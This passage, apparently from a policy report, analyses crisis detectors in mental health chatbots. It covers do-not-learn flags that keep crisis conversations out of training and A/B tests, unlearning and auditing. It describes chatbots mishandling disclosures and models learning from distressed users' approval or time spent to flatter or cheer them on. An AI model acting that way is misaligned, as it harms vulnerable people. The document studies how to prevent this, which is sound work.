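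A detector must also separate current danger from past events. For *CRADLE Bench*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) had clinicians label 600 Reddit posts for seven types of crisis and mark each crisis as past or ongoing. The best single models, all from 2025, recovered 87% to 88% of the clinicians' labels, and a majority vote among three of them recovered 90%. A common error was to mistake a passive wish to die for active suicidal intent. That distinction could determine whether a user sees a phone number or someone calls for help.

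A content filter also stopped Gemini from giving a valid answer on 14 posts. An operator whose software treats a missing answer as "no crisis" would miss such messages without knowing it.

### Risk that builds over several messages

Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source mental health chatbots on 50 direct crisis prompts, and the chatbots gave suitable crisis resources for 85% to 92% of them. All three failed in some simulated conversations where users disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. The researchers' software searched for conversations that went wrong, so the result doesn't measure how often these failures happen. But it does show that a good score on direct statements is weak evidence that a chatbot will handle gradual disclosure well.

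*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a small classifier that processes each user message together with the conversation so far. To test it, psychologists played patients talking to a therapy chatbot, and other psychologists labelled all 1,134 user messages in 67 of the conversations. They marked only 3.7% of the messages as unsafe, though a quarter of the conversations contained at least one.

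With the threshold set to catch 90% of unsafe messages, MindGuard wrongly flagged 3.1% to 4.1% of safe ones, depending on model size. General safety models wrongly flagged 6.6% to 82%. The test included only about 42 unsafe messages, so each one changes the detection rate by more than two percentage points, and small differences between the better models mean little.

The team then connected MindGuard to a chatbot so that each flag inserted an instruction to address the danger. The share of simulated crises in which the chatbot carried on as usual fell from 25.1% to 7.6%. The improvement is less certain because the same language model served as both chatbot and judge.

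Researchers at the same company, Sword Health, later added a second check, which they describe in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026). A larger model reviews every message the classifier flags and rules out figures of speech, academic questions and past events with no sign of current risk. In 662 simulated conversations labelled by five psychologists, the system caught 92% of the risky ones and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. It did no worse in longer conversations.

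Areias and colleagues report very different results for individual messages, with a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 96%. Each message in a conversation gives the detector another chance to detect a crisis or raise a false alarm. The 57% probably understates the detector's sensitivity a little, because a message counted as risky if even one psychologist thought so. Still, an operator that removed only the flagged messages from its training data would leave in more than four in ten of the risky ones. Removing whole flagged conversations would also remove the risky messages that the detector missed within them.

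### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users and 1,500 of them are in crisis. That share, 0.15%, matches OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. Give the detector an invented sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, measured per user. It catches 1,350 people in crisis and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Precision, the share of flagged users who really are in crisis, is

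1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

Nearly nine in ten alarms are false. The next table keeps sensitivity at 90% and changes only the specificity.

| Specificity | Crises caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,350 | 99,850 | 1.3% |
| 95% | 1,350 | 49,925 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | about 100 | 93% |

For half of its flags to be correct, this detector would need a specificity of almost 99.9%. Raising its sensitivity from 90% to 99% would find another 135 people, which matters a great deal to them, but precision would only rise to 13%. Moving down the table takes a better detector, because raising the threshold of an existing one reduces false alarms but misses more crises.

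The same arithmetic applies to real products. Nelson and colleagues projected that if 2% of messages were crises, Verily's filter would have a precision of 72% on messages like the simulated ones. If only 0.15% were crises, precision would be about 16% with the same error rates and about 1% with the error rates from the external set. The 1% figure is too pessimistic for a general chatbot, where most messages have nothing to do with mental health. OpenAI's filter reached 90% in the 2% projection because it had raised only one false alarm in 900 ordinary messages, but it had missed more than half of the crises, so a vendor that advertises only precision may be leaving out many misses.

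A second check by a larger model can remove most false alarms. In tests by Areias and colleagues on messages from the NVIDIA dataset, it cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1.6%, while sensitivity fell only from 88.8% to 87.7%. If a second check did equally well in the invented example, false alarms would drop from 9,985 to about 1,600 and precision would rise to about 45%.

Operators also need to know whether a published figure applies to messages, sessions or users. If a detector has 99.9% specificity per message and its errors are independent, a user who sends 100 ordinary messages a week has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm that week. For 99% of such users to have no false alarms in a week, the detector would need about 99.99% specificity per message. Real errors cluster, since someone writing a murder mystery may trigger the detector all week, so fewer users would get false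 alarms than this calculation suggests. The figures for messages and users can still differ widely.

### Why one threshold is not enough

A detector's score is useful only if the operator decides what to do at each level. Let p be the chance that a user with a given score is in crisis, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the cost of failing to act in a real crisis. Acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

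p > F / (F + M)

Each consequence has different downsides, so each needs its own threshold. The ratios in this table are invented, and people could reasonably argue about all of them.

| Consequence | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | F : M | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar the data from training | Loss of an ordinary conversation | The user's approval may shape the model | 1 : 99 | 1% |
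| Show a helpline | An irrelevant banner | The user may not see a number they need | 1 : 49 | 2% |
| Replace the reply | An interrupted conversation | The model improvises in a crisis | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| Alert a friend or relative | A serious breach of privacy | Nobody close to the user knows | 1 : 1 | 50% |

In the base-rate example, the average flagged user had a 12% chance of being in crisis. Given these harms, that is high enough to justify showing a helpline and keeping the data out of training, but too low to justify replacing the reply or alerting a relative. Some flagged users will score far above the average, and the operator can reserve the more drastic steps for them. The mental health company SonderMind (2026) uses a simple version of this approach. Its system does nothing when it finds no issue, shows resources and continues the conversation after a disclosure without an active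 crisis, and blocks the conversation with a fixed message in high-risk situations.

The threshold for replacing a reply should be fairly high because the replacement can itself do harm. Farinhas and colleagues warn that treating every expression of pain as an emergency can damage rapport and make people less willing to disclose. A helpline banner that leaves the model's reply in place is much less disruptive, although users who see it every day may stop noticing it.

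When a false alarm bars a conversation from training, the user sees no difference, and at 99% specificity the operator loses data from only about 1% of its ordinary users. But false alarms will probably be concentrated among people who write about bereavement, old trauma or violent fiction, and a very low threshold could remove many of the conversations from which a model learns to discuss ordinary sadness. The right threshold also depends on what else the flag does. Under a rule like Anthropic's, a false alarm can allow a conversation to be used to train safety models even though the user opted out of training.

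Alerting someone requires the most certainty, and usually a human reviewer. At ChatGPT's size, the invented detector would flag about ten million people a week, far too many for a small team to review. The operator would have to send reviewers only the highest-scoring cases, so the reviewers would never see some real crises.

All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about one in five users with a score of 20% is in crisis. A test set in which half the messages are crises cannot establish this for a product in which a fraction of a percent of messages are.

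### When to set the flag, and how far it should reach

If a message contains a crisis cue, the software has to decide within seconds whether to show a banner or change the response, using only what the user has written so far. Training happens later, so the operator can hold the transcript and rating aside until the session ends and then run a slower, more accurate model over the whole conversation. Farinhas and colleagues did something similar when they built MindGuard. They labelled its training data with a model that had access to how each conversation ended, which the finished classifier does not.

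The training flag should also cover the session from its start. Areias and colleagues found that their system first flagged a risky conversation an average of 1.9 turns later than the psychologists did. The median delay was zero, so the system was usually on time but sometimes very late. For Tomas, a flag that began with his explicit mention of suicide would miss his earlier remark about his family and the chatbot's cheerful reply, the one an operator should least want the model to learn from. By flagging the whole session, the operator would lose a dozen messages about a cover letter as training data, and the flag can't change what the chatbot has already said to him.

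A flag can also expire too soon within a session. Areias and colleagues kept their safety guidance active across turns while the risk continued, and Stamatis and colleagues describe heightened monitoring that lasts up to five turns or until the session ends. A short period may suit monitoring, which can restart at the next cue, but it does not suit a training flag, because Tomas's thumbs-up and the fifty minutes that followed belong to the same crisis even if he never mentions suicide again.

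It is less clear whether the flag should follow the user into later sessions. MindGuard and the system with the second check both work within one conversation, and neither study tested how long a warning stays useful. A higher base rate of crisis among recently flagged users would be a reason to keep the flag for a while. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people who return the day after disclosing suicidal thoughts are still in crisis (an invented figure). The detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would catch 180 of them and raise 8 false alarms, for a precision of about 96%. With so few false alarms, the operator could lower the threshold for these users to try to catch the 20 it missed. Chandra and colleagues recommend lower thresholds when a user's history suggests risk.

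But a lasting flag is a sensitive health record, and in the base-rate example 88% of the people who carried it would have been flagged wrongly. An operator could reasonably accept weak evidence for excluding a session from training but require a second check before flagging the user. The flag should also expire, since people recover. A one-week flag would still cover Tomas's next two visits.

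## How is a do-not-learn flag built, and what must it reach?

A flag on Tomas's session starts as an extra field in a database. By the time the operator trains its next model, parts of that session may sit in a table of ratings, an experiment report, a memory note and a set of artificial conversations modelled on real ones. The flag works only if every program that copies the session also copies the flag and acts on it. Most of the work is therefore tracking copies, which engineers call data lineage. No company appears to have published the design of a flag triggered by distress, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclose enough about their training to work out where one would have to go.

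### From the detector to the training set

When the detector finds a crisis cue, it writes a record. The record needs the session's identifier, the messages or dates it covers, the uses it forbids and an expiry date. It should also name the detector's version, so that staff can recheck sessions screened by an older one. It doesn't need to give the reason for the flag. If the same field also marks ordinary opt-outs, an employee who sees it learns that the session is off limits but nothing about the user's state of mind. If the software fails to write the record, every later step will treat the session as ordinary.

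The flag can also be lost in storage if it is attached only to the transcript. Operators may keep transcripts, ratings and usage figures in separate systems, which would leave Tomas's thumbs-up unprotected. One remedy is a central register that every program must check before it releases data. If staff later extend a flag from one message to the whole session, the change applies everywhere at once.

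Privacy measures can also separate a flag from the records it should cover. Anthropic de-links chats from the user's ID before using them to improve Claude. OpenAI deletes cleared chats within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. If a user-level flag arrives after that separation, the operator can no longer tell which records it covers. The software should therefore mark each record before removing the user's identity, or give each session a random number that stays with its records afterward. That number makes the session easier to trace, which reduces privacy somewhat. OpenAI also sends portions of users' content to outside companies for annotation, and a flag in OpenAI's own database would not affect a contractor's copy unless it was sent with the data.

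Next, a program gathers sessions into a training set. It has to wait for the slower check of the whole conversation, because a set built an hour after Tomas logs off could include his session before the operator knows he was in crisis. If the flag fails at this step, the chatbot may learn to imitate the cheerful reply to his remark about his family.

In mathematical terms, the flag gives each example a weight of 0 or 1. Training looks for the model settings θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

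L(θ) = (w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ)) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here ℓᵢ measures how badly the model does on example i, and wᵢ is 0 if the example is flagged and 1 otherwise. An example with a weight of 0 adds nothing to the total, so training never adjusts the model to fit it. Deleting the example has the same effect and also keeps the text off the training machines.

The same weight has to apply when the operator trains a reward model, where ℓᵢ measures how badly the model predicts which replies people preferred. If the operator applies the flag to the chatbot's training data but not to the reward model's, Tomas's thumbs-up still affects how the reward model scores replies to other users.

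The training set also depends on whether the operator removes flagged conversations before or after ranking. In their 2024 experiment on simulated users, Williams and colleagues kept the top-rated ten of every 160 conversations. Suppose one of those ten carries a flag. If the operator removes it before ranking, the eleventh-best conversation takes its place and training uses ten. If the operator removes it after ranking, training uses nine, so the flagged conversation's rating has still kept another conversation out. The effect is small, but it repeats in every batch, and an inspection of the final training set would find no flagged data.

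### Why a zero weight leaves the launch decision untouched

An operator can remove every flagged transcript from training and still choose its next model partly on the reactions of people in crisis. In an A/B test, the company computes a separate average for each version v:

M(v) = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ) / k

Each m is one user's rating, time spent or number of return visits, and k is the number of users who tried that version. The formula doesn't include the training weight w, so Tomas counts as one full user even if his transcript has a weight of 0. To exclude him, the operator needs a second weight in the program that computes the experiment's results.

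For thumbs ratings the difference will usually be slight, since so few users are in crisis, but it can be larger for time spent. Suppose that ordinary users spend 10 minutes a week with a chatbot and the 0.15% in crisis spend 200 minutes (invented figures). The people in crisis account for 2.9% of the total time. If a new version keeps them talking for 300 minutes a week and changes nothing for anyone else, average use rises by about 1.5%, and a company that wants more use would count this as progress.

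Selection can also begin long before launch. OpenAI often tests many minor adjustments to its training separately, then combines them into one model. If any of those tests rely on users' reactions, the flag has to apply to those tests too.

Removing flagged users from a test that compares an old chatbot version with a warmer one can bias the results. If the warmer version prompts more people to disclose suicidal thoughts, the detector will flag more of its users, and the remaining users in the two groups will no longer be comparable. Excluding only people who were flagged before the test began avoids this, but it leaves in everyone whose crisis started during the test. An operator could report the results under both exclusion rules.

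The company also needs to know whether the new version harms the people it has excluded. One workable rule is that their outcomes can block a launch but never count in favour of one. This rule still uses their data to choose between versions, so the flag's written definition has to allow it.

### Memory, summaries and synthetic dialogues

Flagged data can still reach the training set through the chatbot's memory. Suppose the chatbot saves a note that Tomas feels like a burden to his family. A month later he asks for help with a spreadsheet, and the software adds the note to the model's input. The spreadsheet conversation contains no crisis cue, so the detector doesn't flag it. If the operator trains on everything the model received in that conversation, the disclosure enters the training set. The note should carry its own flag, and the program that builds the training set should either remove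 the note or skip the session.

A company's privacy settings may not deal with this. In OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, memory and model training are separate settings, and turning off memory does not disable the safety features that draw on earlier risky conversations. The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in 2026 are a useful test for any flag because their purpose is to carry crisis information into later conversations. Deleting them would remove a protection, so a sensible flag would let the chatbot read them but forbid anyone to train on them. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 internal evaluations, so a training set that included them would also contain some errors about people in danger.

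Other derived data is harder to recognise. An engineer might ask a language model to write 500 artificial conversations modelled on Tomas's session. The names and jobs would be different, and a search for his words would find nothing, but the conversations may reproduce the way he approached the subject and the reply he liked. Test sets can also be derived from users' chats. A test set doesn't change a model's weights, but its results help developers decide which model to release. OpenAI built a set of difficult long conversations "based on real-world scenarios" to measure its models, but did not state whether the scenarios came from users' chats.

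Data lineage systems usually record the sources of every derived item and give the item the strictest restriction that any source carries. This works for a summary of one session, but it would make almost every large report unusable for training. If 1.1% of users carry a flag and a report draws on 1,000 users at random, the chance that none of them is flagged is 0.989¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 60,000. The operator therefore has to remove flagged sessions before combining the data, because nobody can separate them afterwards.

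### How far the flag reaches, and what it forbids

An operator has to choose how much of a user's data the flag covers.

| Scope | What it excludes for Tomas | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Message | His statement about suicide | His thumbs-up and the next fifty minutes stay in |
| Session | The whole first evening | His next two visits depend on new detections |
| Time window | Everything he writes for, say, a week | Ordinary chats from that week go too |
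| User | Everything he writes, before and after | It discards unrelated data and creates a lasting health record |

For the reasons given earlier, a session flag with a short time window suits most training decisions.

The flag must also specify which uses of a chat it forbids. The strictest version forbids all use, which makes it the easiest to explain and audit, but it also removes real examples from which a model could learn to handle a crisis better. That loss is smaller if the operator has another source of examples. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal responses to mental health prompts, and an operator can pay for such examples without using Tomas's chat.

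A weaker version forbids only using the person's reactions as a reward. Tomas's messages can be used as prompts, but a clinician or a safety rule scores the replies, and his thumbs-up, session length and return visits don't affect the scores. This directly addresses the incentive found in the simulated-user experiments. It does little to protect his privacy, because people and machines still process what he wrote.

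A third version allows the data to train safety classifiers and nothing else. Training on real conversations would help detectors with the indirect cues they miss. But a detector trained only on sessions it has already flagged gets few examples of what it misses, so the operator would also need clinicians to label some sessions that passed as ordinary. If the operator later uses the classifier to score replies during the chatbot's own training, the flagged conversations will still affect the chatbot. A "classifiers only" rule should therefore state whether the classifier may be used as a reward.

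Finally, the operator can require consent. A person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts is poorly placed to weigh a question about model training, and a request then may feel like a condition of getting help. Asking some weeks later would be fairer. But few people would probably agree, and those who recovered may be more willing than those who did not. The data would then make crises look easier to resolve than they are.

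### Excluded by default, or used by default

An operator can use every conversation by default unless a flag forbids it, or hold every conversation back until something releases it. If the detector is down for one day in seven and crises are spread evenly over the week, an operator with the first default uses conversations from about 190 of the 1,350 people whom the detector would have caught in the earlier example. With the second default, that day's conversations stay out until someone runs the check again.

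OpenAI applies the stricter default to some business data. Organisations that build on its models do not share evaluation or fine-tuning data with it unless an account owner turns sharing on, either for all projects or only for selected ones.

Under either default, a working detector that misses a crisis will release that conversation as ordinary. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 weekly users, the operator excludes the data of all 11,335 people whom the detector flags, about 1.1% of users. Most of them were not in crisis, and the detector misses another 150 people who were.

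The exclusion still reduces people in crisis from 0.15% to about 0.015% of the users whose data the operator may use.

If a lower threshold raised sensitivity from 90% to 99% and cut specificity from 99% to 95%, misses would fall from 150 to 15 and the excluded share would rise to 5.1% of users. The change would exclude another 135 people in crisis and 39,940 who are not, so only about one in 297 of the newly excluded people would be in crisis. That is about 0.3%, below the 1% chance above which exclusion was worthwhile under the invented figures used earlier for training data. Excluding these people would be worthwhile only if a miss did more than about 296 times as much harm as a false alarm.

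### What OpenAI and Anthropic now allow

Both companies' published training settings depend on a choice the user made or on the part of the product where the conversation happened, not on the user's state.

Training is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI promises not to train its models on new conversations once a user opts out, but there are two exceptions. A thumbs rating can make the entire conversation available for training, as section one described. OpenAI may also use content from Trusted Access programmes such as Daybreak, which support more sensitive cyber work, to strengthen its safeguards even when the training setting is off.

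Temporary chats are not used for training, but OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that saving one turns it into a regular chat, subject to the account's usual training setting. Someone who talks through a crisis in a temporary chat and saves it to keep a list of people to call could therefore make the conversation available for training.

ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health questions and medical records, comes closer to exclusion by subject. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, the company does not use Health chats, files or memories to train its foundation models, and Health memories do not carry over into the main chats. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated in June 2026, calls this the default but adds that a limited number of staff and contractors might access the data to improve model safety unless the user has opted out. Both documents refer to foundation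 models, so they do not rule out using Health data to train smaller safety models.

Health would also miss many crises, because only certain users can get it and the rule applies only while they are using it. ChatGPT may offer to move a health question there, but Tomas began with a cover letter, and what he wrote in the main chat stays under the main chat's rules.

Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic changed its default in 2025. It had trained only on chats that users actively offered, but now trains on users' chats unless they turn the setting off. Anthropic presents this as a choice that new users make at sign-up. Its nearest equivalent to a temporary chat is the incognito chat, described in *Use incognito chats*. Anthropic doesn't use incognito chats to train Claude or add them to its memory, and users can't convert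 them into regular chats. This makes the exclusion harder to lose by accident, but it also means that users can't keep the conversation in their history.

| Setting | Position on training | What can widen the use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, training setting off | New conversations excluded | Rating a reply, or a Trusted Access session |
| ChatGPT temporary chat | Excluded | Saving the chat |
| ChatGPT Health | Excluded from foundation models by default | Staff access for model safety, unless the user opts out |
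| Claude, training setting off | Excluded | Rating a reply, or a flag for safety review |
| Claude incognito chat | Excluded | No conversion to a regular chat |

### When a safety flag permits more use

A flag that marks a conversation as dangerous can have the opposite effect to a do-not-learn flag. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* repeats the rule mentioned earlier that the company may use a chat flagged for safety review whether or not the user has allowed training, so the safety flag matters most for people who refused.

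| | No safety flag | Flagged for safety review |
|---|---|---|
| User allows training | May improve Claude | May improve Claude and train safety models |
| User has opted out | Not used, unless the user rates a reply or joins a testing programme | May be analysed and used to train models for the Safeguards team |

In the bottom row, detection allows Anthropic to use a conversation it would otherwise not have used. It may use the conversation only to improve how it detects violations of its usage policy and enforces that policy, not for general training. There is a good argument for this rule when the user is a scammer, because people who misuse a chatbot have every reason to opt out, and a detector trained without their conversations would never learn what they do. The argument is weaker for a suicidal user, who has usually broken no rule and may have opted out because they meant to discuss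 something painful.

It is unclear how often this happens to people in crisis. Anthropic does not say on its training page whether the classifier behind Claude.ai's helpline banner also flags a conversation for safety review. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, notes that the privacy policy does not define the criteria for safety flagging. The exception predates the 2025 change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed flagged content to train not only safety classifiers but also "internal generative models".

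An operator that wants to flag conversations for a reviewer or helpline and also forbid training on them should use a separate field for each purpose. If a single field does both, staff who improve the detector may release data that the flag was supposed to protect.

### When the flag arrives after training

Some flags will come late. Tomas may opt out the next morning, or a better detector may find his remark a year later. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if a user turns off the training setting, the company leaves both old and new chats out of future training, but the data remains in training runs already under way and in finished models. OpenAI's promise on opting out covers new conversations.

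The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the flagged data. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls retraining from scratch computationally infeasible in most cases, and even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for the largest models. But chat data typically enters during post-training, so an operator that keeps a copy of the model from before that stage can repeat post-training alone. Companies already do new post-training when they update their models, as OpenAI did for five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so the cheapest course may be to leave the late-flagged data out of the next update.

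That fails if the company builds the next update on top of the current model, because the old influence stays. The influence may also return through the training examples, because OpenAI fine-tunes on ideal responses written by people "or existing models", and an existing model may have learned from Tomas.

The survey also describes an older technique called SISA, which divides the training data into shards so that a deletion requires retraining on only the affected shard. This works well for a handful of deletions. But if 100 late flags fall at random across 20 shards, the chance that any given shard has none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the operator must retrain on nearly everything. The operator could reduce this retraining by putting conversations with borderline detector scores into one shard from the start, since late flags will probably come from those conversations.

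Late flags also don't remove conversations at random. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that deletion requests shouldn't be expected to be uniformly random. An improved detector that rescans old chats will find one kind of conversation, such as indirect disclosures, and removing all of those at once could change the model's behaviour more than removing the same number at random. The paper also compares handling requests as they arrive with handling them in one batch before the company publishes a final model. In the batch case, someone who discovers a problem in the final model has no further chance to act.

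Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by editing the finished model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should reserve the term for making a model approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be removed. Many methods called unlearning do something weaker, such as teaching the model to refuse certain questions or making particular words less likely.

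Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, showed that a model can retain information it no longer reveals. They trained a model to memorise invented details of 400 fictitious people, including postcodes, and then tried to remove some of the details with five unlearning methods. After one method, the model typically answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense, but the method had only pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking of possible characters. By reading the ranking from the bottom, the team recovered up to 97% of the postcodes that were meant to be removed.

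A postcode that a model was drilled to memorise is easy to target for unlearning, but a chat that appeared once in training may leave no recoverable text. The lasting influence that matters for a do-not-learn flag is more likely to be a habit. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. Making it fail on those problems proves little if it keeps the general skill it gained from them. Similarly, an operator could erase every trace of Tomas's words and still leave the model slightly more inclined to cheer people on when they hint at despair. There is no good evidence that any current unlearning method removes this kind of influence.

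*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a further risk of removal, which is that deleting one person's data can compromise the privacy of others who never asked for deletion. All of this favours catching the conversation before training, even if that means many false alarms.

### How an auditor could test the exclusion

The simplest test is to plant conversations and trace them through the system. An auditor invents crisis sessions, some that state the distress openly and some that only hint at it, and puts a harmless, unique phrase in each. They run the sessions from ordinary accounts with training and memory turned on, and press thumbs-up. Weeks later, they search every training set, reward-model set, experiment table and memory store for the phrases and session numbers.

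If the detector flagged 300 such sessions and none turned up where it shouldn't, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar flagged sessions leak, because (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The auditor should separately count sessions that the detector never flagged, because those are detection failures, and the remedy is a better detector or a lower threshold.

Searching for phrases will miss rewritten data, so the auditor should also pick derived items, such as synthetic dialogues, and ask for a list of the data each was made from. An item with no recorded sources counts as an audit finding. For A/B tests, the auditor can recompute the results with and without flagged users and see which version matches the figures staff used to approve the launch. Another useful test is to switch off the detector in a test copy of the system and check that unchecked conversations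 wait instead of going straight into training.

Testing the model itself is harder. A low score on questions about the removed data is weak evidence that the data is gone, because a model that refuses every question would also score low. Yoon and colleagues praise benchmarks that compare the edited model with one retrained without the data. An operator could run a small version of this comparison by training one small model through its normal process and two more on data from which the auditor has removed the flagged sessions by hand. The two hand-cleaned models will differ slightly by chance. If the first model differs from them clearly more than they differ from each other, flagged sessions probably got into its training data. The comparison should include replies to people in distress, because the influence of those sessions may not show up anywhere else.

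For some of this work, auditors will need more access than an ordinary user has. Hu and colleagues argue that an outside auditor must inspect a model's internals to confirm that information is gone, and their postcode result supports this. Access to the training records matters at least as much here, because most ways of losing a flag leave evidence in the data long before anyone could detect the loss in the model.

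The 150 missed crises are the hardest to check. In the example, they are among 988,665 unflagged users, or about one in 6,600. To find ten of them by random sampling, clinicians would have to read the conversations of roughly 66,000 people, nearly all of whom were never in crisis. Sampling mainly from sessions that scored just below the detector's threshold would take far less reading and intrude on fewer people. It would find the borderline misses, but probably not the crises that the detector scored near zero.

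## What is a frozen response policy, and how is one written, approved and changed?

Even if Tomas's conversation is kept out of training, the chatbot's reply to the next person who mentions suicide can change when the operator installs a new model, edits the system prompt or moves the detector's threshold. A frozen response policy requires formal review of such changes, but it covers only the parts of the system that the operator has named.

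### Six things an operator can freeze

| Part | What freezing it settles | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The exact text a person reads | Who gets the text, and when |
| Decision rules | Which situation leads to which kind of reply | The sentences in the reply |
| Helpline directory | Which services appear in each country | Whether those services still answer |
| System prompt | The model's standing instructions | How closely the model follows them |
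| Model version | The weights | The words the software picks, and the conversation the model reads |
| Detector threshold | The score at which the crisis policy takes over | The scores themselves, if staff retrain the detector |

If an operator freezes only one part of the system, changes to other parts can still affect who sees the approved response. Suppose an operator freezes the text of its crisis message, then raises the detector's threshold from 20% to 40% after complaints about false alarms. People who score 30% no longer see the message, even though its text hasn't changed.

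The helpline directory has to change because services close, move and alter their hours, so the operator should freeze the procedure for updating it instead of the entries. The procedure should specify who may edit an entry and who calls the number before the entry goes live.

Claude and ChatGPT use little fixed wording with a person in crisis. Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm combines the detector and banner described earlier with a model trained to respond with empathy and refer people to human help. The detector also looks for users who want to help someone else in distress. The banner offers the 988 line and Crisis Text Line in the United States, and regional services elsewhere.

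OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes small messages such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in". They can be triggered by what the user types or by a page open in ChatGPT Atlas, the company's browser. Both companies get local helplines from ThroughLine, so one wrong entry in its listings could reach users of both products.

### Five designs, from most to least fixed

| Design | What it guarantees | How it fails |
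|---|---|---|
| One static message | Every flagged user reads the same approved text | It cannot respond to what the person says |
| Decision tree | Clinicians can read every path in advance | An unexpected answer leads down the wrong path |
| Selection from a bank of vetted replies | Every sentence has approval | The software picks a sentence that doesn't fit |
| Pinned model with a fixed prompt | The operator knows which weights and instructions produced the reply | The reply varies, and nobody has read it beforehand |
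| Free generation checked by fixed rules | Software tests every reply against stated rules | The check misreads the exchange, or the harm falls outside the rules |

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, compares what the large AI companies had published by February 2026. Google's Gemini was near the static end. If its filter assigned a high probability that a prompt concerned suicide or self-harm, Gemini showed crisis resources and did not continue the conversation. ChatGPT was closer to the other end. Its replies could include grounding exercises, which turn a person's attention to their immediate surroundings.

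A static message is easy to approve because a clinician can read all of it. But if Tomas replies that he already called the number and nobody picked up, the chatbot sends him the number again.

In a decision tree, the answer to each question determines the next step. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (2026) evaluates a current rule-based chatbot that provides education, not crisis care. Such designs work poorly when people type something the designers didn't expect. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users of Tessa, a scripted chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder.

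Tessa asked one user how they might avoid conversations that criticize people's bodies. The user wrote that they were only hurting themselves with such talk. The phrase "hurting myself" triggered a crisis script, which asked about thoughts of suicide. The user said no, then said no again when the script asked whether they wanted to stop talking. The exchange looped for ten more lines until the user left and did not come back.

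With a bank of vetted replies, the software can match its answer more closely to what the person wrote. But a reply that is harmless on its own can be harmful as an answer to a particular message. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told them to pat themselves on the back. The designers replaced the praise with thanks for thinking about the question, but the new line still didn't address the user's answer. Clinicians therefore need to approve combinations of message and reply. In a hypothetical system with 40 kinds of message and 50 replies, there would be 2,000 combinations, though a clinician could rule most of them out quickly.

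Pinning a model means staying on one version of its weights. The replies can still differ because the model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks among the words at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how often it picks an unlikely one. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. A temperature of 0.7 changes the probabilities of two candidate words from 80% and 20% to about 88% and 12%. If a reply involves twenty such choices, the software picks the more likely word every time in only about 8% of runs, since 0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.08.

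At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable word, which removes the variation caused by random word choice. The conversation still varies, though. OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards can weaken over long chats, and this can happen with a pinned model too.

### What a vetted reply contains, and when it ends

In any of these designs, clinicians have to decide what a good reply should do. Areias and colleagues wrote a protocol for this, drawing on clinical guidelines, a standard suicide-risk questionnaire and safety planning. When someone discloses a risk of self-harm, the chatbot should acknowledge it with empathy, openly express concern for their safety, and avoid minimising or normalising the thoughts. If danger seems imminent, it should encourage the person to contact a crisis service. If the meaning is unclear, it should ask for clarification before escalating.

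The protocol differs when the danger is to other people. The chatbot may ask whether there is a current risk, but it does not press for names, places or times. In cases of abuse or neglect, it puts the affected person's safety first and does not try to determine whether the abuse happened.

Here is an invented reply to Tomas, which no clinician has approved: "Thank you for telling me. I'm concerned about your safety. Are you in danger right now? If you are, please call emergency services or this crisis line. We can keep talking afterwards." A clinician might object that the question about danger comes before the crisis line, or that it doesn't mention suicide. A review settles such points in advance so that the model does not have to during the crisis.

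A phone number is only part of the clinical response. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. A clinician and patient write a safety plan together, listing warning signs, ways of coping, people to turn to, emergency contacts and steps to make any means of suicide harder to reach. A decision tree could fix the questions and their order, but the answers have to come from the person. Clinicians also use a "warm handoff", connecting the patient directly with the next person who will help. A banner that starts a call with one tap is closer to this than a number in a paragraph, although it doesn't provide anyone to introduce the caller.

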